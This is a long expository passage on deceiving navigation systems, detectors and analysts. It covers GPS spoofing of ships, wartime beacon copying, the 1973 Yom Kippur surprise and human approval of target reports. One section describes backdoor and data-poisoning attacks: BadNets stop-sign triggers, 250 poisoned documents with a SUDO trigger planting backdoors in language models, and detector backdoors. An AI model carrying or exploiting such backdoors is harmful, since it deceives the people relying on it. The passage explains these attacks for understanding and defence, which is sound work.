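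The offset first grew at 0.5 m per second, slowly enough to pass for an ocean current, and at that rate the yacht would be 200 m off its line in about seven minutes. At the yacht's speed of roughly 15 knots, correcting for the false drift took a heading change of less than 4°. Once the yacht was 200 m off, the team raised the rate to 2 m per second, which they meant to be obvious. Correcting for that took a change of about 15°. At 700 m they stopped increasing the offset, and the yacht continued parallel to its planned track. Throughout the test, the captain kept the displayed position within 200 m of the planned line.

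The chart showed the yacht moving in a straight line while its wake curved behind it. Humphreys said everyone on board could feel the yacht turn. But the turn gave the crew no reason for suspicion, because the captain had just ordered it.

The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* points out that the captain and crew knew about the test beforehand and were out of sight of land. The test is therefore good evidence of what the instruments showed, but weaker evidence of how long an unsuspecting crew would have kept making corrections. The attackers also had a clear view of the antennas from the upper deck and could track the yacht's true position from the real signals. An attacker on another boat would have to estimate that position by radar, a task Bhatti and Humphreys consider routine.

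### Why no alarm sounded

Bhatti and Humphreys write that "fraud is different from faults". The yacht's equipment could warn of a lost signal, but the receivers never lost theirs. A second receiver did not help, because both antennas picked up the same counterfeit signals.

The gyrocompass hardly depends on GPS and showed the yacht's true heading. That heading was a few degrees off the planned course, as a crew expects when steering against a current. The yacht's speed log was out of order, but even a working one would not have exposed the false current, because a log measures the yacht's speed through the water, not the movement of the water itself.

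### The grounding of the *MSC Antonia*

On 10 May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals in the Red Sea. A claims firm quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *MSC Antonia still stranded after running aground off Jeddah* placed the ship about 20 nautical miles northwest of Jeddah. Salvage took more than five weeks.

Most of the evidence for spoofing comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position. The position normally comes from the ship's own GPS receiver, so spoofing the receiver makes the ship broadcast a false track. Before the grounding, the *Antonia*'s track made large jumps and at one point placed the ship about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025).

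*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of false track in data from January 2025. The bulk carrier *Charmous* and at least 11 other ships near Port Sudan suddenly appeared to move along straight lines whose latitude matched that of the *Antonia*'s false track to five decimal places of a degree, or about a metre. The *Antonia*'s receiver therefore very likely accepted false signals, probably from a source that had been operating for months.

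It is less certain that those signals caused the grounding. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Windward, a shipping intelligence firm, called spoofing the likely cause. Two days later, an expert at the tracking company Pole Star Global concluded more firmly that GPS interference was the cause (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*). He called it jamming but described fake signals, which would make it spoofing. Both conclusions are private firms' interpretations of tracking data. The ship's operator, MSC, has not publicly confirmed spoofing, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, and the shipowners' association BIMCO writes that a ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. No official investigation report appears to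 be public. Raymaker and colleagues traced the false tracks but relied on other sources for the cause of the grounding.

Maritime authorities have confirmed interference in the area but have not confirmed that it contributed to the accident. The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea* (2025) quotes an analyst who said that UKMTO, a British office that warns merchant shipping, had reported GPS interference in the days before the grounding. MSCIO (2025), the information service of the EU's naval mission in the region, issued an alert on 18 May and advised ships in affected areas to consider traditional, non-electronic navigation.

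It is also unclear whether the crew believed the false position. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* reports that the ship seemed to jump hundreds of miles south and set off in a new direction, and that the crew became disoriented. Few officers would believe such a jump. If that account is right, the spoofing, much like jamming, left the crew without a usable position close to shoals. The display could also have shown a believable false position at some other moment, as the yacht's did. Bridge recordings and the crew's testimony might settle this.

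### Thousands of ships and a few accidents

Raymaker's team at Georgia Tech studied AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged positions on land, speeds above 60 knots, and positions more than 5 km from the one predicted by a model of the ship's motion. They counted a ship as anomalous only if at least 70% of its reports in a half-hour window failed one of these checks. The team then looked for places where many ships were anomalous at the same time, since a transmitter that is faulty or deliberately sending false data affects only one ship.

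RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports on a study that found 17,936 incidents on 2,663 ships, about 0.7% of the ships studied. Half of the incidents lasted 40 minutes or less. They clustered in 31 areas, 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing, and 13 of those 22 matched spoofing that others had already documented. The study came out in September 2026 and is due to appear at a leading computer-security conference in 2027.

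These figures are a lower bound. The *White Rose* was never more than about 700 m from its displayed position, so it would have passed the 5 km check. The study therefore counts mostly crude deceptions, and nobody knows how common careful ones are.

Interference grew much worse around the Strait of Hormuz when the war in Iran began. Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships on 28 February 2026 alone, Hunt (2026) reports for CNN in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*. Lloyd's List Intelligence, another commercial data firm, counted 655 ships and 1,735 incidents from the start of the war to 3 March. The firms must have used different areas or definitions, since Windward counted more ships in one day than Lloyd's List Intelligence did in several. Both counts include jamming as well as false signals, so neither shows how many crews saw a false position.

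Interference also occurs far from wars. On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages, and nearby aircraft had similar problems. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that a GPS test was the likely cause, according to the minutes of a harbour committee. One container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, but every ship reached port safely.

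Accidents are rare by comparison. Faragher counts two groundings and one collision caused by interference in 2025, with a combined cost of about $100 million. The number is probably low partly because many false positions are obviously wrong. For example, dozens of ships near Gaza suddenly appeared to be at an airport in Jordan. Militaries often send these signals to divert drones and missiles, and ships happen to be within range. Ships in open water also have more room for error than ships near a reef.

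Some ships falsify their own AIS positions to deceive people far away. Raymaker and colleagues estimate that between 16 and 215 ships under sanctions did so during their study. Port staff can see a tanker at the quay, but an analyst tracking it by AIS cannot. Lloyd's List had a similar problem with the *Antonia*, whose AIS data stayed unreliable after the grounding, so it used satellite pictures. These showed a ship of the right size at a berth in Jeddah on 16 June, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *MSC ship sails through Bab el Mandeb for first time*.

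### Copying German radio beacons

Early in the Second World War, Britain deceived German bomber crews by interfering with their navigation instruments. At night the crews found their way partly by radio beacons. A direction finder on the aircraft gave the bearing of a beacon, and bearings to two beacons crossed at the aircraft's position. British stations picked up the beacons' signals and retransmitted them from elsewhere on the same frequency, usually with more power. The British called such a station a "meacon", short for "masking beacon".

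The direction finder worked correctly and the signal sounded right, but the bearing could point to the British transmitter. A pilot who set his course by a bearing that was 30° off would be about 100 km from his intended position after flying 200 km. A navigator could compare the bearing with a position estimated from speed, heading and time. But he could not measure the wind precisely at night above cloud, so he might blame the wind for the difference, just as a captain might blame a current.

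Copying one beacon falsified only one bearing, so a navigator could check it against others. A single spoofer can deceive every civilian GPS receiver within range. Rebroadcasting also deceives GPS receivers. A receiver that accepts the rebroadcast signals calculates the position of the antenna that picked them up, because the extra delay is the same for every satellite and changes only the calculated clock error.

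### A second source and a reason to use it

An officer who sees only the GPS position adds no protection against spoofing, however experienced they are. To catch a false position, the officer needs information that the spoofer has not falsified, and much of the equipment on a bridge does not provide it.

| Source | Do false GPS signals affect it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Second GPS receiver | Yes | It receives the same counterfeits |
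| Other ships' AIS positions | Yes | Nearby ships may be broadcasting false positions too |
| Compass and speed log | Hardly | A slow false drift looks like a current |
| Inertial navigation, which tracks motion from acceleration and rotation | No, if it runs separately | Its errors grow with time |
| Radar compared with the charted coast | Not the echoes | It reaches about 20 km at best, and echoes often fit the chart poorly |
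| Echo sounder compared with charted depth | Not the depth | It measures only beneath the ship and helps little over a flat seabed |
| Landmarks and stars | No | The crew needs clear weather and something to sight |

A second source of position information helps only if the crew consults it. In June 1995, the GPS antenna cable of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* accidentally came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The crew did not notice that the system had switched to estimating the ship's position from compass and speed, and the error grew to 31 km. Near Nantucket, they misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. Even when a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, they kept trusting the display, which had always been reliable. The ship ran aground minutes later.

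How often the crew checks also matters. Officers working on paper charts fixed their position at least once an hour, and every three minutes in difficult waters. At the yacht's first drift rate of 0.5 m per second, a ship could be 1.8 km off course after an hour but only 90 m after three minutes. Hourly checks may be enough in mid-ocean but not on the approach to a harbour.

A warning gives the crew a reason to check their position more often, and near a coast an officer can do so by taking a bearing on a lighthouse. A warning hardly helped the radiologists find erased tumours, because they had only the scans to go by. The Georgia Tech map could allow earlier warnings to crews, since it shows false tracks near Port Sudan four months before the *Antonia* ran aground.

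### Software that checks the position

Software can compare positions every few seconds without getting tired, and it can easily catch the cruder deceptions. The Georgia Tech checks for impossible speeds and positions on land would flag a ship that jumped to an airport. But the crew would learn only that the position is wrong, and would still need another way to find out where they are. This may have been the *Antonia*'s problem.

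A slow drift is much harder to detect. Bhatti and Humphreys designed a detector that predicts the ship's position from its compass, speed and previous GPS positions, then compares the prediction with the next GPS reading. It calculates

q = (north–south gap / its usual size)² + (east–west gap / its usual size)²

and raises an alarm when q exceeds a threshold λ. The threshold depends on how many false alarms the crew will accept:

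λ = 2 ln(average time between false alarms / time between tests)

With one false alarm a month and a test every 250 seconds, λ is about 18.5. A gap in one direction must then be about 4.3 times its usual size to set off the alarm.

If tests are too close together, a slow drift adds too little between them to stand out from normal errors, but if they are too far apart, the attacker can finish before the next one. For a ship that must stay within 3 km of its line, the best interval was about 100 minutes, and the detector would still miss about 67% of the most dangerous attacks. For a limit of 200 m, it would miss about 90%. If the ship could safely stray 7 km, the detector would catch nearly all of them.

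The team ran the detector on the yacht's records with five test schedules. It missed the slow drift with all five, but with four it caught the faster drift before the yacht was 700 m off its line. Bhatti and Humphreys doubt that any detector using a ship's usual navigation sensors could reliably catch the slow attack in time. An officer with the same instruments would probably do no better out of sight of land. Near land, an officer who takes bearings has better information than this detector and could catch a drift that it misses.

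Software can also check the signals themselves, which no officer can do by eye. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its counterfeits from one place. Two antennas a distance b apart receive the same wave at slightly different points in its cycle. The difference, in cycles, is

(b / wavelength) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the signal's direction and the line joining the antennas. GPS signals have a wavelength of about 19 cm, so with antennas 1 m apart the difference is 5.3 cycles for a signal arriving along that line and zero for one arriving at right angles to it. Real satellites produce many different values, but signals from a single transmitter all produce the same one. Bhatti and Humphreys consider this method especially promising for ships, which have room for two antennas. It could catch even a slow drift, because it does not depend on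 the position looking wrong. An attacker with several transmitters in different places would be harder to catch this way.

Automatic checks also depend on how the equipment is connected. In October 2025 the Australian research ship *Nuyina* briefly ran aground off Heard Island, with no spoofing involved. The crew had switched off its navigational echo sounders to avoid disturbing a scientific one. The scientific sounder still measured depth, but it was not connected to the ship's navigation system, so it could not trigger an alarm there, according to The Maritime Executive's *Switched Off Navigation Sounders a Factor in Nuyina Grounding Says ATSB* (2026). Its operator had to telephone the bridge to report a depth of 15 m.

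According to RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, the British government wants the International Maritime Organization to approve eLoran, a radio-navigation system with transmitters on land, as a position source for ships' electronic charts. Software could then compare the GPS position with a second one, which the crew could use if GPS failed. An attacker could try to imitate eLoran as well, but would have to falsify both systems so that their positions agreed.

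## Poisoned training data and conditioned analysts

A GPS spoofer has to transmit while the ship is under way. Other deceivers do most of their work long beforehand, by corrupting what the observer has learned, so that the observer may misread even accurate information. Someone who poisons a detector's training data can make it overlook a truck months later. An army that repeatedly holds harmless exercises can teach enemy analysts to dismiss a real mobilisation.

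### A yellow square on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) supposes that a customer pays an outside company to train a network. The customer chooses the network's design, so a dishonest trainer cannot add a secret component and has to hide any backdoor in the weights.

Researchers started with 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs, sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some of the pictures, added a mark about the size of a Post-it note to each copied sign, and labelled the marked stop signs "speed limit". Then they trained a network on the originals and the copies together. To match both the correct and the false labels, the network had to learn that the mark overrides everything else about a stop sign.

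| Mark | Marked stop signs read as speed limits | Average accuracy on unmarked signs | Accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Poisoning with the square or the flower hardly changed average accuracy on unmarked signs. But all three poisoned networks became worse at recognising real speed-limit signs, and the one poisoned with the bomb lost 12 points of accuracy. A customer with an unpoisoned network for comparison might have noticed this, but few customers have one, because they hire a trainer to avoid training a network themselves.

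The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trick can work outdoors, but not how often.

The mark alone does little harm. In another version of the attack, the team trained the network to give any wrong answer when a sign carried the yellow square. That network classified only 1.3% of marked signs correctly, compared with 82% for a network trained on clean data. Unlike the designer of an adversarial patch, an attacker who plants a backdoor creates the weakness he exploits, so he can choose a mark that is easy to print and inconspicuous.

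### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Test pictures normally carry no triggers, so the adversary's share q is zero in the earlier formula, E = (1 − q)e + qa, and the test measures only the ordinary error rate e. A network with a backdoor that works on 90% of triggered pictures can therefore get the same score as a network with no backdoor.

Testers could add marks themselves, but they would have to guess the right one. A square of just nine cells, each in one of eight colours, has about 134 million versions. Marks that resemble the trigger may also work, which would make guessing easier, but an attacker can train the network to ignore them.

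Looking inside the network is more promising. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the mark was present, but they did so by comparing marked pictures with unmarked ones, which a defender who does not know the mark cannot do. A defender can instead compute, for each class, the smallest mark that would make the network assign pictures of everything else to that class. If one class needs a far smaller mark than the others, somebody may have planted a backdoor. This search suits small marks that work on every kind of object, but it could easily miss one that affects only stop signs.

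Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a network trained on American traffic signs, with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square, and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network got 74.9% of unmarked signs right but only 61.6% of signs with the yellow square. When they strengthened the backdoor neurons twentyfold before retraining, accuracy fell to 68.3% on unmarked signs and 45.1% on marked ones. An army that adapts a public model to recognize military vehicles could inherit a backdoor in the same way, even if all its own pictures are clean.

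### How much poison it takes

In an experiment with handwritten digits, the BadNets attack still worked when marked copies made up only 10% of the training pictures. Few attackers could supply a tenth of the data for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share matters at all for language models, which learn from text. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

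Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred randomly chosen words and word fragments. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. A hundred such documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

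The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training and is among the least harmful backdoors. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also tested backdoors that made existing models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. Phrases similar to the German trigger did not activate the backdoor, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

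Nobody has shown that 250 pictures would be enough to poison an aerial detector, but that many would be easier to find than 250 documents in a language model's training data. In a set of 10,000 pictures they would make up 2.5%, and an engineer who looked at 100 pictures at random would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. The largest language model in the study was trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). At 1,000 tokens per document, somebody who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one. The engineer would also have to recognise the poisoned picture, which is easy if a stop sign is labelled "speed limit" but may not be if the label is correct.

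Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data. The defender has this advantage only if they do inspect it. Anthropic adds that the attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training set rather than producing enough of it.

### Detectors that learn to see nothing

A trigger can make a poisoned detector report an object that is not there, misclassify one or all of the objects in a picture, or overlook an object. *BadDet+* (2026) credits Chan and colleagues with defining these main kinds of error in 2022. Other researchers have since trained detectors to overlook anyone wearing a particular T-shirt, and used ordinary objects such as a basketball as triggers.

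Some attacks do not need false labels. *BadDet+* describes a 2023 attack in which the attackers put the trigger into empty background, where "no object" is the correct label. The detector learns that the trigger means "no object" and later ignores an object that carries it. An army could try this without breaking into anyone's computer. If it knew that the enemy trained detectors on footage of the army's roads, it could set up a distinctive panel beside hundreds of empty lay-bys and later fix the same panel to its trucks. No army is known to have done so, and the panels might have no effect, since the army would not control which frames the enemy's engineers used.

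The trigger must also work outdoors. *BadDet+* cites a 2024 study in which digitally inserted triggers carried over poorly to real objects such as traffic signs. The study's team improved its attack by adding pictures of physical triggers to the training data. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes research on detector backdoors as still in its early stages, with most methods tying one trigger to one object. *DETOUR* (2026) compares attacks partly by whether their triggers work in different views and at any position in the picture. Changes in view and position also weakened printed patches. A backdoor should be less affected, because the attacker can include the trigger at many angles and sizes in the training data, but it will still fail when the trigger shrinks to less than a pixel or two.

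None of these papers describes a case from a war, and no army appears to have publicly confirmed a backdoor in a detector it uses. This is weak evidence that there are none, because an army that found one would have good reason to keep it secret, and some armies may not have looked.

### Exercises on the Suez Canal

On 6 October 1973 Egypt attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal while Syria attacked on the Golan Heights. Israel's defence depended on early warning to call up its reserves, and it did not mobilise them in time. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the 19 days of fighting.

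The preparations had been in plain view, but earlier visible preparations had come to nothing. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, declared 1971 "the Year of Decision", let it pass without attacking and made further threats in 1972. By 1973 Israeli intelligence regarded his threats as empty, according to Jewish Virtual Library. The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026) recounts that Egypt held exercises near the canal from May to August. Israel at first prepared for battle each time but gradually became less alert as the exercises became routine.

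In September Egypt prepared another exercise and called up reservists. Its press reported that the exercise would run from 1 to 7 October. On 4 October Egypt began to send reservists home and let soldiers go on pilgrimage to Mecca, knowing that Israel watched the pilgrims. The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* describes how Israeli intelligence believed the build-up was one of the Egyptian army's annual exercises. Arieh Shalev, who headed research in military intelligence, told the prime minister that the risk of war was low and reminded her that his service had been right in May.

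An analyst can learn correctly from every false alarm and still be deceived, because the enemy produces the data the analyst learns from. Bayes' rule, used in the chapter on decoys to tell real gun trucks from dummies, also applies here. An army that is about to attack will almost certainly mobilise, so the strength of the warning depends on how often it mobilises without attacking. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of an attack in a given week are 1:50 before any warning. If Egypt mobilises in one peaceful week out of 20, a mobilisation multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the chance of war to 29%. If Egypt's summer exercises increase that rate to one peaceful week out of four, a mobilisation multiplies the odds by only 4 and the chance of war is 7%.

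### The theory that explained the warnings away

Exercises could not explain everything Israel knew. Brookings describes how King Hussein of Jordan, officially an enemy, flew in secretly on 25 September and warned Israeli leaders that war was coming. Military intelligence mostly doubted him. Syria had about 850 tanks near the Golan front, up from 250 six months earlier. On the night of 4 October, Israeli eavesdroppers learned that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Syria.

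Israeli analysts interpreted these signs through a theory they called "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could offset Israel's air superiority, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Shalom (2024) quotes David Makovsky's summary that Egypt "would not start a war it could not win". A low opinion of Sadat made the theory easier to believe. Ofer Israeli quotes a profile in which military intelligence called him narrow-minded and "a mediocre statesman".

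The theory had rested on good information, but Sadat changed his plans in 1972. He decided on a limited war, in which his troops would take a strip of land under cover of anti-aircraft missiles to force negotiations. This plan did not require the long-range weapons the analysts were waiting for.

The evacuation of the families was a different kind of warning from a mobilisation, because no exercise had made it routine. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, later testified that it had troubled him because he could not explain it. Suppose an evacuation like this is 50 times as likely when war is near. For the analyst in the example, who has seen the summer's exercises, it raises the chance of war from 7% to 80%. Another analyst, who trusts the theory and starts from odds of 1:5,000, reaches only 4% after the same mobilisation and evacuation. On these figures, the exercises alone would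 not have kept Israel from mobilising, and the theory did more harm than they did.

This is one reason deceivers find it easier to confirm a belief than to change it. Convincing the second analyst that war was coming would have taken overwhelming evidence, whereas Egypt only had to offer a harmless explanation for what he saw. People also tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of what they already think, so the same tanks can strengthen one analyst's belief that war is coming and another's belief that it isn't. The Allies also exploited an existing belief before the Normandy landings in 1944, when they encouraged Hitler's expectation that they would land at the Pas de Calais.

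### What historians dispute

The May alarm, the best-known of Egypt's false alarms, may not have been a false alarm. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses minutes from the time to reject the usual account, in which Egypt was about to attack in the spring of 1973 and Israel deterred it, partly by calling up reserves. It argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent, and that the call-up was for an Independence Day parade. If so, The Week's account of an army that rushed to its positions at each exercise is too simple. But Shalev still used May as an argument in October, so the memory of a false alarm could mislead people whether or not it was accurate.

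The same article suggests that the theory was less rigid than it seems. Libyan and Iraqi warplanes reached Egypt in April, which met the theory's condition for war. The government then told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, but the army disregarded the order when the time came. By this account, Israel corrected its belief in the spring and later returned to the old one.

Historians also disagree about how much the Egyptian deception achieved. *Strategic Deception in 1973 War* notes that some regard it as a highly skilled operation and others as a minor part of Egypt's plans, and that too few archival sources exist to settle how Egypt planned it. Egypt's army had to practise before crossing the canal, so some of the exercises would probably have taken place even if nobody had meant to mislead Israel.

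The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed a "persistent adherence" to the theory, and its findings led to Zeira's removal, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014). In an interview reported by Aderet (2023), Uri Bar-Joseph, who has written extensively on the war, attributes the failure essentially to Zeira. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) holds the military leadership equally responsible for failing to notice Sadat's change of strategy. Zeira later blamed Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat who spied for Israel, and claimed that Marwan had been a double agent. Most intelligence officers dismiss this, since Marwan did warn Israel the night before the attack. If Bar-Joseph is right, replacing Zeira would have been a sufficient remedy, but not if the whole institution shared his belief.

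### Whaley's catalogue of surprises

Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, made the first large attempt to count how often surprise depends on deception. He catalogued 68 cases of strategic surprise, deception or both from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968, and added 47 smaller examples and 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception. He concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, no matter how experienced their victims are at deception.

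Whaley's way of collecting cases makes this conclusion less certain. His catalogue includes only cases that histories already identified as surprise or deception. A false plan that the enemy never noticed changes nothing and leaves few traces, so failures are probably missing. Only six of the cases were labelled as deception when he found them. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule to look closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise.

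The rule is sensible for investigating a single attack, but it can bias comparisons across many. Suppose that deception was present in 60% of all attacks and had no effect on whether they achieved surprise. If investigators search closely after surprise attacks and find every deception, but search casually after other attacks and find half, the records will show deception in 60% of the surprise attacks and 30% of the others. Deception will appear to help attackers achieve surprise even though it had no effect. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that deception often accompanied surprise, but weaker evidence of how much surprise it caused.

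Whaley argued that large operations nearly always leak, so a deceiver should not rely on secrecy. Instead, the deceiver should offer a false explanation that fits the enemy's experience better than the truth does, so that the enemy becomes "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Egypt could not hide an army beside a canal 200 metres wide, but it could give Israeli observers a familiar reason for the army to be there.

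### Access and precision

A poisoner needs a way into the data or the supply chain, such as a public website, a contractor who labels pictures or a model that others download. Egypt needed no access to Israeli intelligence, because Israel was already watching the canal and Egypt controlled what there was to see. But calling up reservists was expensive, and every exercise gave Israel another chance to study how the Egyptian army would cross.

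A backdoor is far more precise than conditioning analysts. The attacker chooses the mark that triggers it and the error that follows, can test both on a copy of the detector, and can leave the detector working normally until the attack. In the BadNets tests, the detector made the intended mistake on more than 90% of marked stop signs. Egypt could not rehearse on a copy of Israeli intelligence, and it had one attempt. It could make analysts less likely to react to a mobilisation, but a different officer, or one more report from a trusted spy, could still have led Israel to call up its reserves days earlier.

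A backdoor can also remain in a model unused for years if nobody retrains it, while analysts who see no exercises for a year may start to take mobilisations seriously again. So Egypt had to keep repeating its exercises until the attack.

### Finding the corruption and undoing it

Egypt conducted its exercises openly, so a search for secret tampering would have found nothing. Comparing each build-up with the previous ones might have helped. Software could have flagged the threefold rise in Syrian tanks since the spring by comparing the counts, without any theory about Sadat. However, software trained on the summer's exercises to predict attacks would have learned the same false lesson as the analysts.

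Engineers who find a backdoor can remove the poisoned examples, retrain the model and replace every copy with the corrected version. If they retrain without finding the examples, they may plant the backdoor again. Whaley noticed a related mistake among intelligence analysts, who identified dummy tanks and guns and then deleted them from their maps. He advised them to map the dummies as well and ask what plan the pattern suggested. Engineers who find mislabelled pictures could also look for a pattern. If they delete the pictures one by one as clerical errors, they may never notice that all of them contain a yellow square.

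Israel could not retrain its analysts on clean data, so it changed who did the analysis. The Agranat Commission recommended ending military intelligence's monopoly on national assessments and encouraging analysts to challenge the prevailing view. It also recommended strengthening rival teams in the Mossad and the foreign ministry, though such teams help most if they do not share the same assumptions.

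The experience also pushed analysts towards the opposite error. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin making peace, military intelligence thought the visit might be part of a deception. Amos Yadlin, a later head of the service, said in 2013 that for several decades the trauma had kept it too focused on warnings of war.

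## People who approve a machine's target reports

When people doubt target-finding software, armies often reply that a person must approve its reports before anyone acts on them, an arrangement called a human in the loop. Brave1, for example, says that a person authorises every Hornet strike. Human approval protects against deception only if the person can see the machine's mistake and is willing to overrule it. Radiologists missed about 90% of erased tumours, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* trusted a wrong position until the ship ran aground, but none of them had the job of checking a detector's reports.

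### What an approver can correct

In the usual arrangement, the detector searches all the imagery and sends what it finds to an analyst. As with the striped trucks, the analyst never gets to judge what the detector has missed, which is the reason Adhikari and colleagues gave for hiding aircraft from software. Let m be the share of real targets that the detector misses, and h the share that the analyst misses or wrongly rejects. A target counts as found only if both accept it, so together they miss

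1 − (1 − m)(1 − h)

In the invented example with the printed pattern, the detector missed 60% of the trucks that carried it and the analyst missed 5%. When the analyst approves the detector's reports, the two together miss 62%. This is slightly worse than the detector alone because the analyst sometimes rejects a correct report and has no way to report a truck the detector missed.

If the analyst and the detector each search everything independently, and a report from either is enough, a truck escapes only when both miss it. The miss rate is then mh, or 3%.

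The effect on false alarms is the opposite. Suppose the detector reports 20% of the harmless objects in view, and the analyst would report 10%.

| Arrangement | Real trucks missed | Harmless objects reported |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 60% | 20% |
| Analyst alone | 5% | 10% |
| Analyst approves the detector's reports | 62% | 2% |
| Both search, and either report counts | 3% | 28% |

Having a person approve the machine's target reports is a good safeguard against shadows, sheds and crude dummies, but it doesn't help when a pattern hides trucks from the detector, because the person never receives a report of them. Approval may be a reasonable choice for an army that mainly fears hitting the wrong thing. If the army fears overlooking an attack, it needs somebody to search the imagery in which the detector found nothing.

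The 3% assumes that the analyst is no more likely to miss a truck that the detector has missed than any other truck. When their errors overlap, h must be the analyst's miss rate on the trucks that the detector missed. Overlap can do little harm in this example, because the two together report everything the analyst would report alone and so miss at most 5%. It does more harm when a trick works on both. Suppose that half the trucks are under good nets, where each observer misses 90%, and half are bare, where each misses 10%. Each observer then misses 50% overall, and the formula predicts that both will miss the same 25% of the trucks. In fact, they both miss 81% of the netted trucks and 1% of the bare ones, or 41% of the total.

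The same applies to decoys. A shed that a detector mistakes for a truck seldom fools an analyst, but a good dummy truck fools both. Multiplying the detector's error rate by the analyst's therefore makes human approval look safer than it is.

### The price of searching twice

Armies buy detectors because they lack the people to search everything. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that an American army corps used Maven with twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. That saving in staff would largely disappear if analysts also searched all the imagery themselves.

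In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which software replaced one of them. This halved the number of independent human readings and found about as many cancers, but the number of disagreements that somebody had to settle rose by 38%. The trial measured workload and ordinary accuracy, but not resistance to deception, because nobody was trying to hide the cancers from the software.

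An army could also have analysts search a random tenth of the imagery without seeing the detector's output. This would find few extra trucks, lowering the miss rate in the invented example from 62% to about 56%. Its main use would be to expose the trick. If 100 trucks with the pattern drive past and the detector misses 60, about six of those appear in the sample, and the analysts find nearly all six. If the detector missed its usual 1%, ten such samples would contain an average of one missed truck in total, so the detector's owners could infer from a handful of unreported trucks that something had changed.

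### When there is almost nothing to find

The analyst's 5% miss rate may not hold either. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Part of the reason is boredom, but a perfectly attentive observer would do the same. In the bell-curve model used earlier for altered photographs, suppose that the evidence from a place with a truck is on average d standard deviations stronger than the evidence from an empty place. If a share p of places contain trucks, an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a truck when the evidence exceeds

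d / 2 + ln((1 − p) / p) / d

With d at 3, this observer misses 7% of trucks when half the places contain one, 22% when a tenth do and 51% when one in a hundred does. The trucks are equally visible in all three cases. As they become rarer, a doubtful shape is less likely to be a truck, so the observer requires stronger evidence before reporting it.

A detector makes this worse for anyone searching the remaining imagery, because it has already removed most of the trucks that were easy to find. If the analyst misses half of the trucks that remain, the two observers in the example together miss 30% of trucks with the pattern, ten times the 3% predicted by the formula. Commanders can lower the analyst's threshold again by insisting that a missed truck is far worse than a false alarm. But if only one place in a hundred has a truck, an observer using the threshold that gave 7% misses would be right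 in only about one report in eight.

Looking only at the detector's reports is easier in this respect, because a good detector's reports contain many real targets. Decoys reduce that advantage by lowering the share of real targets, so a decoy can help to hide a truck even when the analyst recognises the decoy. If the share of real trucks among the reports falls from a half to a quarter, the same observer rejects 13% of the real trucks instead of 7%.

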